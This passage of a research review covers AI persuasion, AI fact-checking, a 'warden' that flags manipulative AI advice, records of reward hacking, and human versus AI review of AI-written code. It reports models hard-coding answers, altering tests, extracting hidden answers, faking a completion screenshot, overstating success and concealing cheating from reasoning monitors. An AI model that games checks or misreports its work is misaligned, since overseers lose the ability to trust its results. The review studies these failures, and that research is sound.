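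Nobody knows which ranking is most accurate, because there is no agreed measure of how persuasive these 15 models are with real people. The low correlation shows that the tests can't all be good measures of one general ability to persuade. It doesn't show whether an AI can predict the effect of a particular text. Testing that requires comparing the AI's predictions with measured changes in people.

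### Forecasting what changes people's minds

A study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), made that comparison and included human forecasters. The researchers collected 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans might answer each version of each survey. The difference between the simulated answers to different versions was GPT-4's prediction of the effect.

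GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Pooling cancels out some individual errors, so pooled forecasts are harder to match than a typical forecaster's. An earlier working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so GPT-4 was not just remembering the results.

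The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Its predictions were less accurate there, but comparable to experts' pooled forecasts.

GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. This would matter little to a campaign choosing the better of two messages, but it would matter a lot if the campaign were deciding whether to pay for either one. The experiments also covered social science in general, so GPT-4 could predict their results well and still fail to predict how a particular person will respond to an argument.

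AI seems to misjudge some kinds of argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of replies to online posts with the posters' verdicts on whether the replies had changed their minds. Replies that relied purely on emotion persuaded 41.7% of posters, but the models on average judged only 24.3% of those replies persuasive. The models also gave too much weight to authority and personal expertise. Other people didn't try to guess the posters' verdicts, so the study is limited evidence of how models compare with humans at judging persuasion.

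### A predictor that makes a better persuader

An imperfect predictor of persuasion can still help make a model more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. A second model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the predictor picked one.

This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

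The result fits Wei's verifier's law, since a check on persuasiveness helped produce more persuasive text. But the check did not measure accuracy, and among the open models the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. Developers who optimize arguments for persuasiveness can therefore make them less accurate.

### How accurate persuasive AI is

In the same study, 76,977 participants talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Another model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of them above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

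Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that they estimated to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model gets more claims wrong when it makes many of them, and that people are persuaded by the number of claims. If so, a persuader might lose fairly little persuasiveness by removing the false ones.

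The audience is unlikely to filter out false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This was a hard test of their ability to spot falsehoods because they were chatting rather than checking sources, but most people encounter political arguments that way.

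### AI and professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers are a better comparison group for an AI that checks claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the AI's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with professionals' ratings. That is high, but we would also need to know how closely professionals' ratings correlate with each other to tell whether the AI did as well as a professional.

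Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to two AI accounts, Grok and Perplexity, in 2025. For a sample of 100 posts, professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok and Perplexity agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often, 54.5% and 57.7% of the time respectively.

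Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly rather than through X agreed with the professionals more often, and their agreement no longer differed significantly from the human figure. But with only 100 posts, the test could easily miss a difference of several points. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a later figure from the same team, 57.9% agreement for Grok-3 on 188 posts.

*Fact-check?* also compared Grok's verdicts with Perplexity's. On posts where Perplexity reached a definite verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 57.9% figure, which comes from a different sample. Some of the agreement may also come from shared mistakes, as with AI judges of research papers.

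Newer models still have this difficulty. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checker from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and tested it on about 300 claims from AI answers about the news. Experts had labelled each claim, and a more senior expert settled disagreements. The fact-checker scored an F1 of 0.69, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, and tended to reject claims the experts had accepted.

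Some of those rejections were reasonable. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 cases in which the AI had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was open to question. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. The experts were told to reject a claim only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, so the AI was often applying a stricter standard rather than getting the facts wrong.

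The experts also disagreed with one another, scoring only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more, at 0.72, on whether an answer was politically neutral, and the AI judge for neutrality also did better, with an F1 score of 0.85.

AI fact-checkers do worst when there is little reliable material to find. In February 2026, reporters at the British charity Full Fact began asking several chatbots about claims just before publishing their own articles on those claims. The chatbots made multiple errors, especially about breaking news, such as saying that footage came from Iran or Israel when it didn't. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models did poorly alone and better when researchers supplied selected evidence,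 though finding the evidence is much of a fact-checker's job.

### An AI that watches the conversation

An argument can mislead without containing a false statement. A broker might describe a fund's best year accurately and leave out its fees. To catch this kind of manipulation, a checker has to follow the conversation and notice what it is leading the listener to believe.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a checker with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help, including which candidate to hire and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a fund with a high broker's fee. In half of the study's conditions, a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and could privately warn the person but not block anything.

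The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, although the warden was an older and weaker model. The warden helped least with hiring, where the 19-point improvement could have been due to chance.

The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the decision that suited the task. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

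Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. It prevents about 35 bad decisions in 100 manipulative conversations and causes about 9 in 100 honest ones. If all bad decisions did equal harm, the warden would be worth using only where at least a fifth of conversations were manipulative. If a bad decision in a manipulative conversation did ten times as much harm as one in an honest conversation, about 2.4% would be enough. These figures slightly overstate the harm the warden causes, because some people who refused an honest AI access to a folder found a safer way to share what it needed.

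Nobody had trained the manipulative AI to get past the warden, so the warden's task was closer to catching ordinary mistakes than to catching work designed to pass its checks. Some of the protection may also have come from the warden's presence making people more suspicious, whatever it wrote. Testing a version that sent warnings at random would help separate this effect from the effect of what the warden wrote.

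### When AI reached human level at each

By May 2026, when the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments ended, AI had overtaken elite debaters and professional canvassers at persuading people by text. It may have reached expert level earlier at predicting what persuades people. GPT-4, released in 2023, could forecast the results of survey experiments about as well as experts' pooled forecasts, while studies of models from the same period did not find that AI was consistently more persuasive than humans.

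This order is uncertain because the forecasts were about average effects in surveys, while the debaters competed in live conversations. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give AI and experienced debaters the same transcripts and ask both how much each conversation had changed the other person's view.

For fact-checking, the order is probably reversed, with persuasion coming first. AI was already more persuasive than experts when the best available comparisons rated it somewhat below professional fact-checkers or roughly level with them. The strongest models of late 2026 might check facts better, but they would need to be tested on claims where the professionals agree. Otherwise, a low score could be due to the answer key as much as to the AI. AI is probably much better at this than ordinary readers, who rarely check anything.

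There is too little evidence to say whether AI learns to judge if an argument's reasoning is fair before or after it learns to persuade. Wachowiak and colleagues showed that an AI can help people resist manipulation, but they didn't compare it with humans doing the same job. A trained negotiator or consumer adviser reading the same conversations might have caught more of the manipulation or raised fewer false alarms.

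## Records of AI passing checks without doing the work

Nobody had trained the manipulative AI in the warden experiment to get past its checker, but developers do train AI against other checkers, such as test suites and LLM judges. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators recorded many cases of reward hacking, in which models passed those checks without doing the work.

### How an accurate check can fail

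Suppose an AI agent has to write a program that finds the shortest delivery route through any set of towns, and ten tests each compare the program's answer for one set of towns with the known answer. An ordinary bug usually makes at least one of the ten answers wrong, so the tests catch it. But a program that stored the ten known answers would pass without finding any routes.

Suppose the task is hard for the agent, and each program it writes has a 1% chance of being right, a 2% chance of being wrong but passing the tests, and a 97% chance of failing them. The tests then reject 97 of every 99 wrong programs, about 98%. A single attempt passes only 3% of the time, but an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of passing at least once, and two-thirds of the programs that pass are wrong.

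Training makes this worse, as it did with the earlier checker that always missed one kind of flaw. One trick may pass the checks on thousands of tasks, whereas the model would have to work out a real solution to each, so the trick earns rewards more reliably. The result resembles the adversary's work in the theoretical debate, although the model need not intend to deceive anyone.

### Training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small experiment on a model whose wrong answers often passed an automatic checker. The model was trained on only 320 attempts, with rewards for those that passed. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of right answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would have thought the model was nearly perfect. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. However, the checker was poor from the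 start, since 56% of the answers it accepted before training were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training fails this way.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and scientific tasks, with an AI grader giving credit for each item on a list of criteria. A stronger reference panel then judged whether the models had earned the credit. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly awarded credit early in training and about 64% by the end. Models of three sizes showed the same pattern. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, gave less undeserved credit but still gave some. The panel also makes mistakes, so part of the remaining disagreement may not be reward hacking.

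*VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar divergence with an AI that graded each step of reasoning. The grader's scores rose rapidly during training, while the share of correct final answers barely changed. But the researchers had chosen hard problems, and correct answers stayed rare under every training method they compared, so there was little real improvement to find.

Developers can sometimes fix a flaw in a checker once they notice it. An agent trained on *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tasks for AI assistants, learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the LLM judge to accept failures. Researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the outputs.

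Some blind spots are harmless. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a grader that OpenAI built to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The grader gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

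Rogero also cites an experiment that tested what OpenAI's o3 did when its instructions conflicted with what it had learned about the grader's preferences. It favored the grader's preferences, increasingly so as training went on.

Training can also spoil a check that used to work. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI can read it for signs of cheating. According to Rogero, if developers make the second AI's verdict part of the reward, models can learn to keep cheating without revealing it in their written reasoning.

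### Evaluations

A model receives no reward when evaluators test it after training, but it may already have learned to seek high scores. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

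METR's estimate of the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) depended heavily on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting every pass as a success makes the model look more than 20 times as capable as it does when cheating counts as failure. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

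METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to have finished. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites the risk report's figures of 44 documented incidents of deception or overreach, and cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. In one incident, an agent offered a fake screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had completed its task. The 44 incidents came from companies' reports as well as METR's own tests, so the count doesn't show how often such incidents occur.

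Rogero quotes a much higher figure from the same report: Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode. The 80% is a share of all attempts and includes cheating that failed, whereas the 16% is a share of successes.

Models can also pass by looking up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, reports on 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark's problems come from public projects that have since fixed them. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the projects' later history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

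If 63% of the passes came from lookups, that would be about 55 of every 100 tasks, yet the model's score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those 55 without looking up the answer. The retrieved fixes were also real, so the tests accepted working code. The score misrepresented the model's ability, but a user who only wanted the bug fixed might not have minded.

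In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), coding agents cheated much more often when the tests were faulty. The study gave them 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that they could read and edit. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each hard-coded answers or altered the tests at most 2.1% of the time. On the other nine, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Even a correct program can fail such tests, so faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified may encourage cheating as well as reject good work.

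*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on three machine-learning tasks, each with an optional shortcut planted in it. The agents' cheating rates ranged from 21% for Kimi to 76% for Claude Opus. These rates can't be used to estimate cheating in everyday work, which seldom has a planted shortcut.

Telling a model not to cheat may make little difference. Rogero reports results from a 2025 METR test in which the cheating rate was 80% both with the original instructions and after METR added "Please do not cheat". The rate was 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

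It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Blocking access to the published answers to SWE-Bench Pro lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and the newer Opus 4.8's by fourteen, but the drop did not grow similarly among GPT models. Gabor and colleagues found that cheating fell among successive Anthropic reasoning models, but they used the same problems throughout and couldn't rule out that newer models cheat on harder problems instead. The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero reports that the models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests.

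### Ordinary use

Rates are lower in records of everyday work. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which nearly 2% contained a flagrant or highly consequential case of an agent overstating its success, and nearly 2% contained such a case of an agent weakening tests and reviews. The difference is unsurprising because evaluators choose hard tasks and sometimes plant shortcuts, while many everyday sessions are routine.

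Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed account in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their results, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. They did this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

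In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its operations so that a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model said it had kept the old functions deliberately, to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

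Greenblatt also used separate copies of the AI as reviewers, which helped. But misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewers that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Their ratings could be a poor measure of progress, because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less.

This account is based mostly on Greenblatt's own use, along with other people's impressions, and it gives few figures on how often the problems occurred. Greenblatt often left agents to work alone for long periods on very hard tasks, and expected ordinary users to see fewer of these problems. It was often unclear whether a model was misleading its user or had made a mistake.

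In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company agreed that the behavior was real and important but found it less frightening than other kinds of misalignment. The employee argued that current models weren't scheming against their developers and would generally admit mistakes when asked. Another commenter thought that employees in large organizations also hide mistakes to look competent, and that the habit might be easier to correct in AI.

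Some users had seen the same problems. One complained that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something, causing a test to fail, then claimed that the test had been failing all along. Another found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the essay, was better at finishing the whole task.

AI can also overstate its findings when its job is to check work. A commenter who runs a software security company said that when models found no real flaws in a customer's code, they reported harmless features as problems. An AI reviewer trained to look useful may raise false alarms for much the same reason that an AI doing the work claims false successes.

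Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that, for tasks as hard to check as the ones in the essay, these problems would be greatly reduced within a year. But Greenblatt thought similar behavior was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can judge the result.

### Has doing outrun checking?

Rogero links the spread of reward hacking in software to coding agents becoming too capable for their checkers, and suggests that checking may become the bottleneck. A less worrying explanation is that developers relied on low-effort checks when better ones were available.

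A high rate of cheating isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right. An agent that games a check usually hasn't done the task, and Greenblatt saw the most cheating on very hard tasks. The agent has become good at passing checks, but that may be little evidence of how well it does the work.

The records also make checkers look better than they are, because cheating that nobody noticed was never recorded. METR warns that if future models show much less bad behavior, they may have learned to avoid detection.

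On coding benchmarks, better checks often caught the cheating. Gabor and colleagues had GPT-5 read programs written by Codex and Claude Code. On the problems with fair tests, GPT-5 missed no known case of cheating and raised one false alarm. Hidden tests did worse, passing three Claude Code programs that used shortcuts instead of solving the general problem. But there were only 12 known cases in all, and people only spot-checked the programs that no automatic method had flagged, so GPT-5 could have missed others.

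*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that other AI judges relied too much on the user's approval of the work and tended to dismiss sham solutions as poor engineering. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a model could recognize certain methods as reward hacking but excused them when it judged its own actions. A developer who has a model check its own work may therefore miss cheating that the model can recognize.

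Weak checks probably explain most of the recorded cheating on coding benchmarks, since people caught or prevented much of it by reading the code or blocking access to the answers. The possibility that AI has surpassed its checkers' abilities is more plausible on long, open-ended tasks, because Greenblatt's reviewers could be fooled even when they knew what to look for. But one person's experience is thin evidence for that.

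A direct test would start with work that has passed its original check, including some known cases of cheating. Researchers would run hidden tests on it, then have an AI read the full record of each run, then give experts plenty of time to review it. If the AI caught nearly all the problems the experts found, the bad work had passed because the original check was too weak.

They would also need to train the generator against the stronger checker and repeat the comparison, because a checker that catches tricks aimed at a weaker one may still miss new tricks aimed at itself. If the checker missed a growing share of cheating as generators improved, that would be good evidence that checking was falling behind. The experiment with medical and scientific tasks came closest to this, but it used a reference panel instead of experts with plenty of time.

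## Records of who checks AI work in practice

Companies use AI more to write code than to approve it. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October, Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both figures can be true because an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it.

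Neither figure shows how carefully anyone read the code before approving it. The best public records of that are on GitHub, where anyone can see who commented on a change to an open project.

### Who reviews AI-written changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes and only AI reviews for another 23%. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

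People often leave no comments on human work either. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 AI-written changes with 5,574 human-written ones in projects that had both.

| Recorded reviewers | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones, counting changes with no review in both totals. On AI-written changes, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes. Someone who writes such an instruction may have studied the code or may only have noticed that a test failed. If a maintainer reads a change and approves it without commenting, the study treats it as unreviewed, so people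 probably looked at some of the 61% counted as having no review.

AI reviews of AI-written code were rare until 2025. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found fewer than 100 AI-written changes with an AI review in the first quarter of 2025 and around 80,000 in the third. Over their full study period, January 2024 to April 2026, AI reviewed 8.8% of 2.83 million AI-written changes. The share was 35% in Duma and colleagues' sample, probably because popular projects are more likely to install an AI reviewer. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could count only reviews and changes that carried a recognizable signature from an AI product.

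In 84% of the cases found, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. Most of these cases involved Copilot. It isn't clear how often a model was judging its own work, since one product may run several models and two products may share one. The records also leave out human reviews, so they can't show how often AI was the only reviewer.

### More code, fewer comments per line

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, each about a particular block of code. In only 6,519 of them did people review AI-written code. Those conversations had 11.8% more rounds of comments than the ones in which people reviewed human-written code. The averages were about 1.97 and 1.76 comments, a difference of roughly one extra comment in every five conversations.

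Some of the extra comments had little to do with the quality of the code. In one 16-turn conversation, an AI agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

AI reviewers started 55.7% of all the conversations, though Zhong and colleagues had chosen only projects with at least 100 AI-reviewed changes. More than 85% of the conversations that AI started ended without any follow-up. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested.

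Human reviewers have written fewer comments per line as the amount of code has grown. Bodkin and colleagues examined merged changes in projects run by 224 organizations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. People still formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and a slightly smaller share of those that did. These rates are much higher than Duma and colleagues' partly because they include approvals without comments. But human reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per line as before on changes without signs of AI use, and 36% as many on changes with such signs.

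A contributor who submits 2.83 times as much code and gets 46% as many comments per line gets about 1.3 times as many comments in total. So reviewers may be working as hard as before while giving each line less attention. Newer code may also have fewer faults worth mentioning, which a count of comments can't rule out.

People at AI companies describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first copy's output. These are only two people's remarks, but they describe a decision made because there was too much output to read, not because anyone had tested how well the second copy reviews.

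### The verification burden

Outside software, there are few public records of who checks AI work, so most evidence comes from surveys and experiments. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, reviews some of it in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association. She uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort it takes to decide whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. An executive assistant who drafts itineraries with AI told Feigh that she now sets aside time to check them because she has caught so many problems.

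Feigh argues that checking differs from creating in ways that make it tiring. Writers usually know when a draft is good enough, but checkers don't know whether an error exists or what it would look like, so they can't easily tell when to stop. Any correction also needs checking, and a search that finds no errors feels like wasted effort. People also become less vigilant when a machine is usually right. Airport screeners similarly miss rare threats more often than common ones.

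AI may not help people much with the checking they most need help with. In one study that Feigh cites, showing people the AI's reasoning helped them catch its mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. In another, people were less likely to correct a mistake they had found if correcting it took more work.

Feigh also cites a 2025 randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The extra time included writing instructions and waiting for answers as well as checking, and the tools are now old. Other trials have found that AI makes office work faster. Feigh accepts that the studies don't establish how much time checking takes in general, only that drafting speed is an incomplete measure of productivity.

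### When AI finds more errors than one person can confirm

AI can add to people's checking work even when it is used to check. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years and traditionally credits the first person to find each one with $2.56. His notice, *Moratorium* (2026), explains that readers using language models now send reports much faster than he can read them. He won't look at any sent after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question.

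The number of error reports had been growing since about May. *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) covers a lecture in December in which Knuth said that single emails listed 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200, and that as many as 300 reports arrived on some days. At two minutes each, 300 reports would take ten hours to go through.

Knuth concluded from random sampling that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors other readers had already sent. He doesn't say how many were false alarms. Some were valuable, including one from an AI agent that found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested a correction. A program that grouped identical reports might remove most of the reports, but somebody would still have to confirm the rest, and Knuth wants to do that himself.

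More than 15% of the reports to curl's security reward program used to describe real flaws. From 2025 the share was below 5%, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026). Maintainers had to read at least 20 reports on average to find a real flaw, up from about seven. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, citing poor AI-generated reports among other reasons. The percentages cover all reports, including those people wrote without AI, so they don't measure AI's error rate.

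Knuth's readers and curl's reporters used AI to search for errors and left someone else to confirm what it found. Leike argues that people can easily confirm a bug once a model points it out. That still applies to each report, but it doesn't help much when there are hundreds of reports a day, especially if most are repeats or wrong.

### Has checking become the scarce input?

These queues fit Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, in which the cost of producing work falls much faster than the cost of human checking. Suppose a company pays $100 to have a report written and $20 to have it checked. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $1, checking rises from a sixth of the total cost to 95%, even though it still costs $20. Unchecked reports would also pile up, like the formal proofs waiting for experts to audit them.

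The company could release unchecked reports, or have AI check them. Catalini and his co-authors expect competition to push companies toward both, as Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. They call AI checking a "tempting shortcut" because two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. They also expect human checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to check by doing junior work and AI is taking over some of it.

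Knuth's moratorium fits this argument well, and so does the fall in comments per line. The GitHub records also contain both shortcuts, since most AI-written changes in popular projects had either no recorded review or only an AI review. But in the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare AI-written and human-written changes, people skipped visible review of the human-written ones just as often. Reviewers' time was probably scarce before AI started writing code, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

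The argument is weaker as a forecast that checking will stay scarce. AI reviews on GitHub typically begin within minutes of a change being submitted, and the records show no sign of a shortage of them. Human attention is scarce, but how much that matters depends on whether AI reviews are good enough to replace it, which can't be determined from the model.

The economist Tom Cunningham draws a distinction that could explain where people will trust AI to check work. Cunningham calls a property internal if it depends on human judgment, such as whether a joke is funny, and external if it depends on facts about the world, such as whether a drug works. Internal properties usually take little time and money to verify, while external ones take a lot. Cunningham expects AI to make an author's reputation matter less for internal properties and more for external ones.

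Cunningham also offers a simple model of reputation. A reader's impression of a piece of work is s = q + p, where q is its quality and p its polish. Polish used to be a useful clue to quality, because people who did good work also tended to present it well. If AI makes polish easy, everyone's p is high, and readers rely more on reputation. They can rely on it less if AI instead makes q easy to measure. Cunningham thinks this second effect could be large, since AI may be relatively better at refereeing work than at writing it, and predicts that documents will come with checklists of properties that several models have verified.

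So far, the records of security reports fit the first effect better. Newsroom America reports that in July 2026 GitHub limited how many reports new researchers could send to its own reward program until they had a track record. In October, GitHub introduced security report forms that require supporting evidence. These forms are closer to Cunningham's checklist, except that the reporter supplies the evidence and a person still has to judge it.

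The distinction between internal and external properties fits less well here. A single report of an error in one of Knuth's books may take only minutes to check, with no need to wait years for outcomes in the world. Checking took a lot of work because there were so many reports. Human judgment can also take a lot of work, as when scientists disagree about whether a paper is important. Cunningham lists the quality of an academic paper among the things that are hard to verify, which suggests that whether human judgment settles a question and whether the answer is easy to verify should be treated separately.

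### Why people keep checking, or stop

These records show that people have handed over more of the writing of code to AI than the reviewing. They may have kept the reviewing for reasons unrelated to how well AI does it, so the records don't establish that AI is better at writing code than at reviewing it.

One reason people still review AI-written code is that someone has to be responsible for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners experienced in code review. Respondents didn't reject all AI-written changes, but they wanted somebody who could explain the change, answer questions and look after the code once it was merged. Without such a person, even a correct change could be unwelcome. The paper also cites a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, 118 of which had a policy on AI. Of those policies,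 78% allowed AI assistance and 74% required human involvement, a requirement that a more accurate AI reviewer would not satisfy.

Liability can also lead companies to keep requiring human signatures. Catalini expects the profits to go to companies that can take responsibility when AI's output goes wrong, a business he calls "liability as a service".

Habit probably matters too. In the same projects, people helped review AI-written and human-written changes equally often, as we would expect if maintainers kept their old routine when AI wrote the change. Habit can also favor AI reviewers. Copilot reviews nearly all Copilot-written changes that get an AI review, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest that such reviews may be part of how the product works. A team that leaves the feature on may not have compared Copilot with any other reviewer.

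Knuth's own case shows that what people delegate to AI can be a poor guide to its ability. Earlier in 2026 Claude had found a construction that had eluded him for several weeks, and his paper about it began "Shock! Shock!" He still insists on verifying every correction to his books himself, because he wants to take personal responsibility for getting them right.

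## What each order would mean for overseeing AI

People who supervise AI on work beyond their expertise can't judge that work the way Knuth can judge a correction to his own book, so they need other reasons to accept it. The reasons available to them depend on whether AI first becomes reliable at checking work, at doing it, or at checking in some fields and doing in others.

### If checking comes first

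If AI learned to check work before it learned to do it, supervisors would have competent AI reviewers before they had to accept much work that they couldn't follow. A reviewer could point out a flaw, and the supervisor would only have to confirm it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a supervisor, using a weaker model as the supervisor. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles and defended its answers, and the weaker model judged whether they were right. In some runs, the critic also commented on each answer. With three of five pairs of models, the critic reduced the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its false rejection rate. With the other two, the critic made no difference. It was about as bad as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones,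 and the judge often summarized the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that supervisors need a reviewer who is better than they are at judging answers, and that they still have to check what it tells them.

They also need to know whether the reviewer found the real flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, programming and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors. One part contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. An AI that rejects bad work for the wrong reason may be relying on a clue that won't appear in the next piece of bad work.

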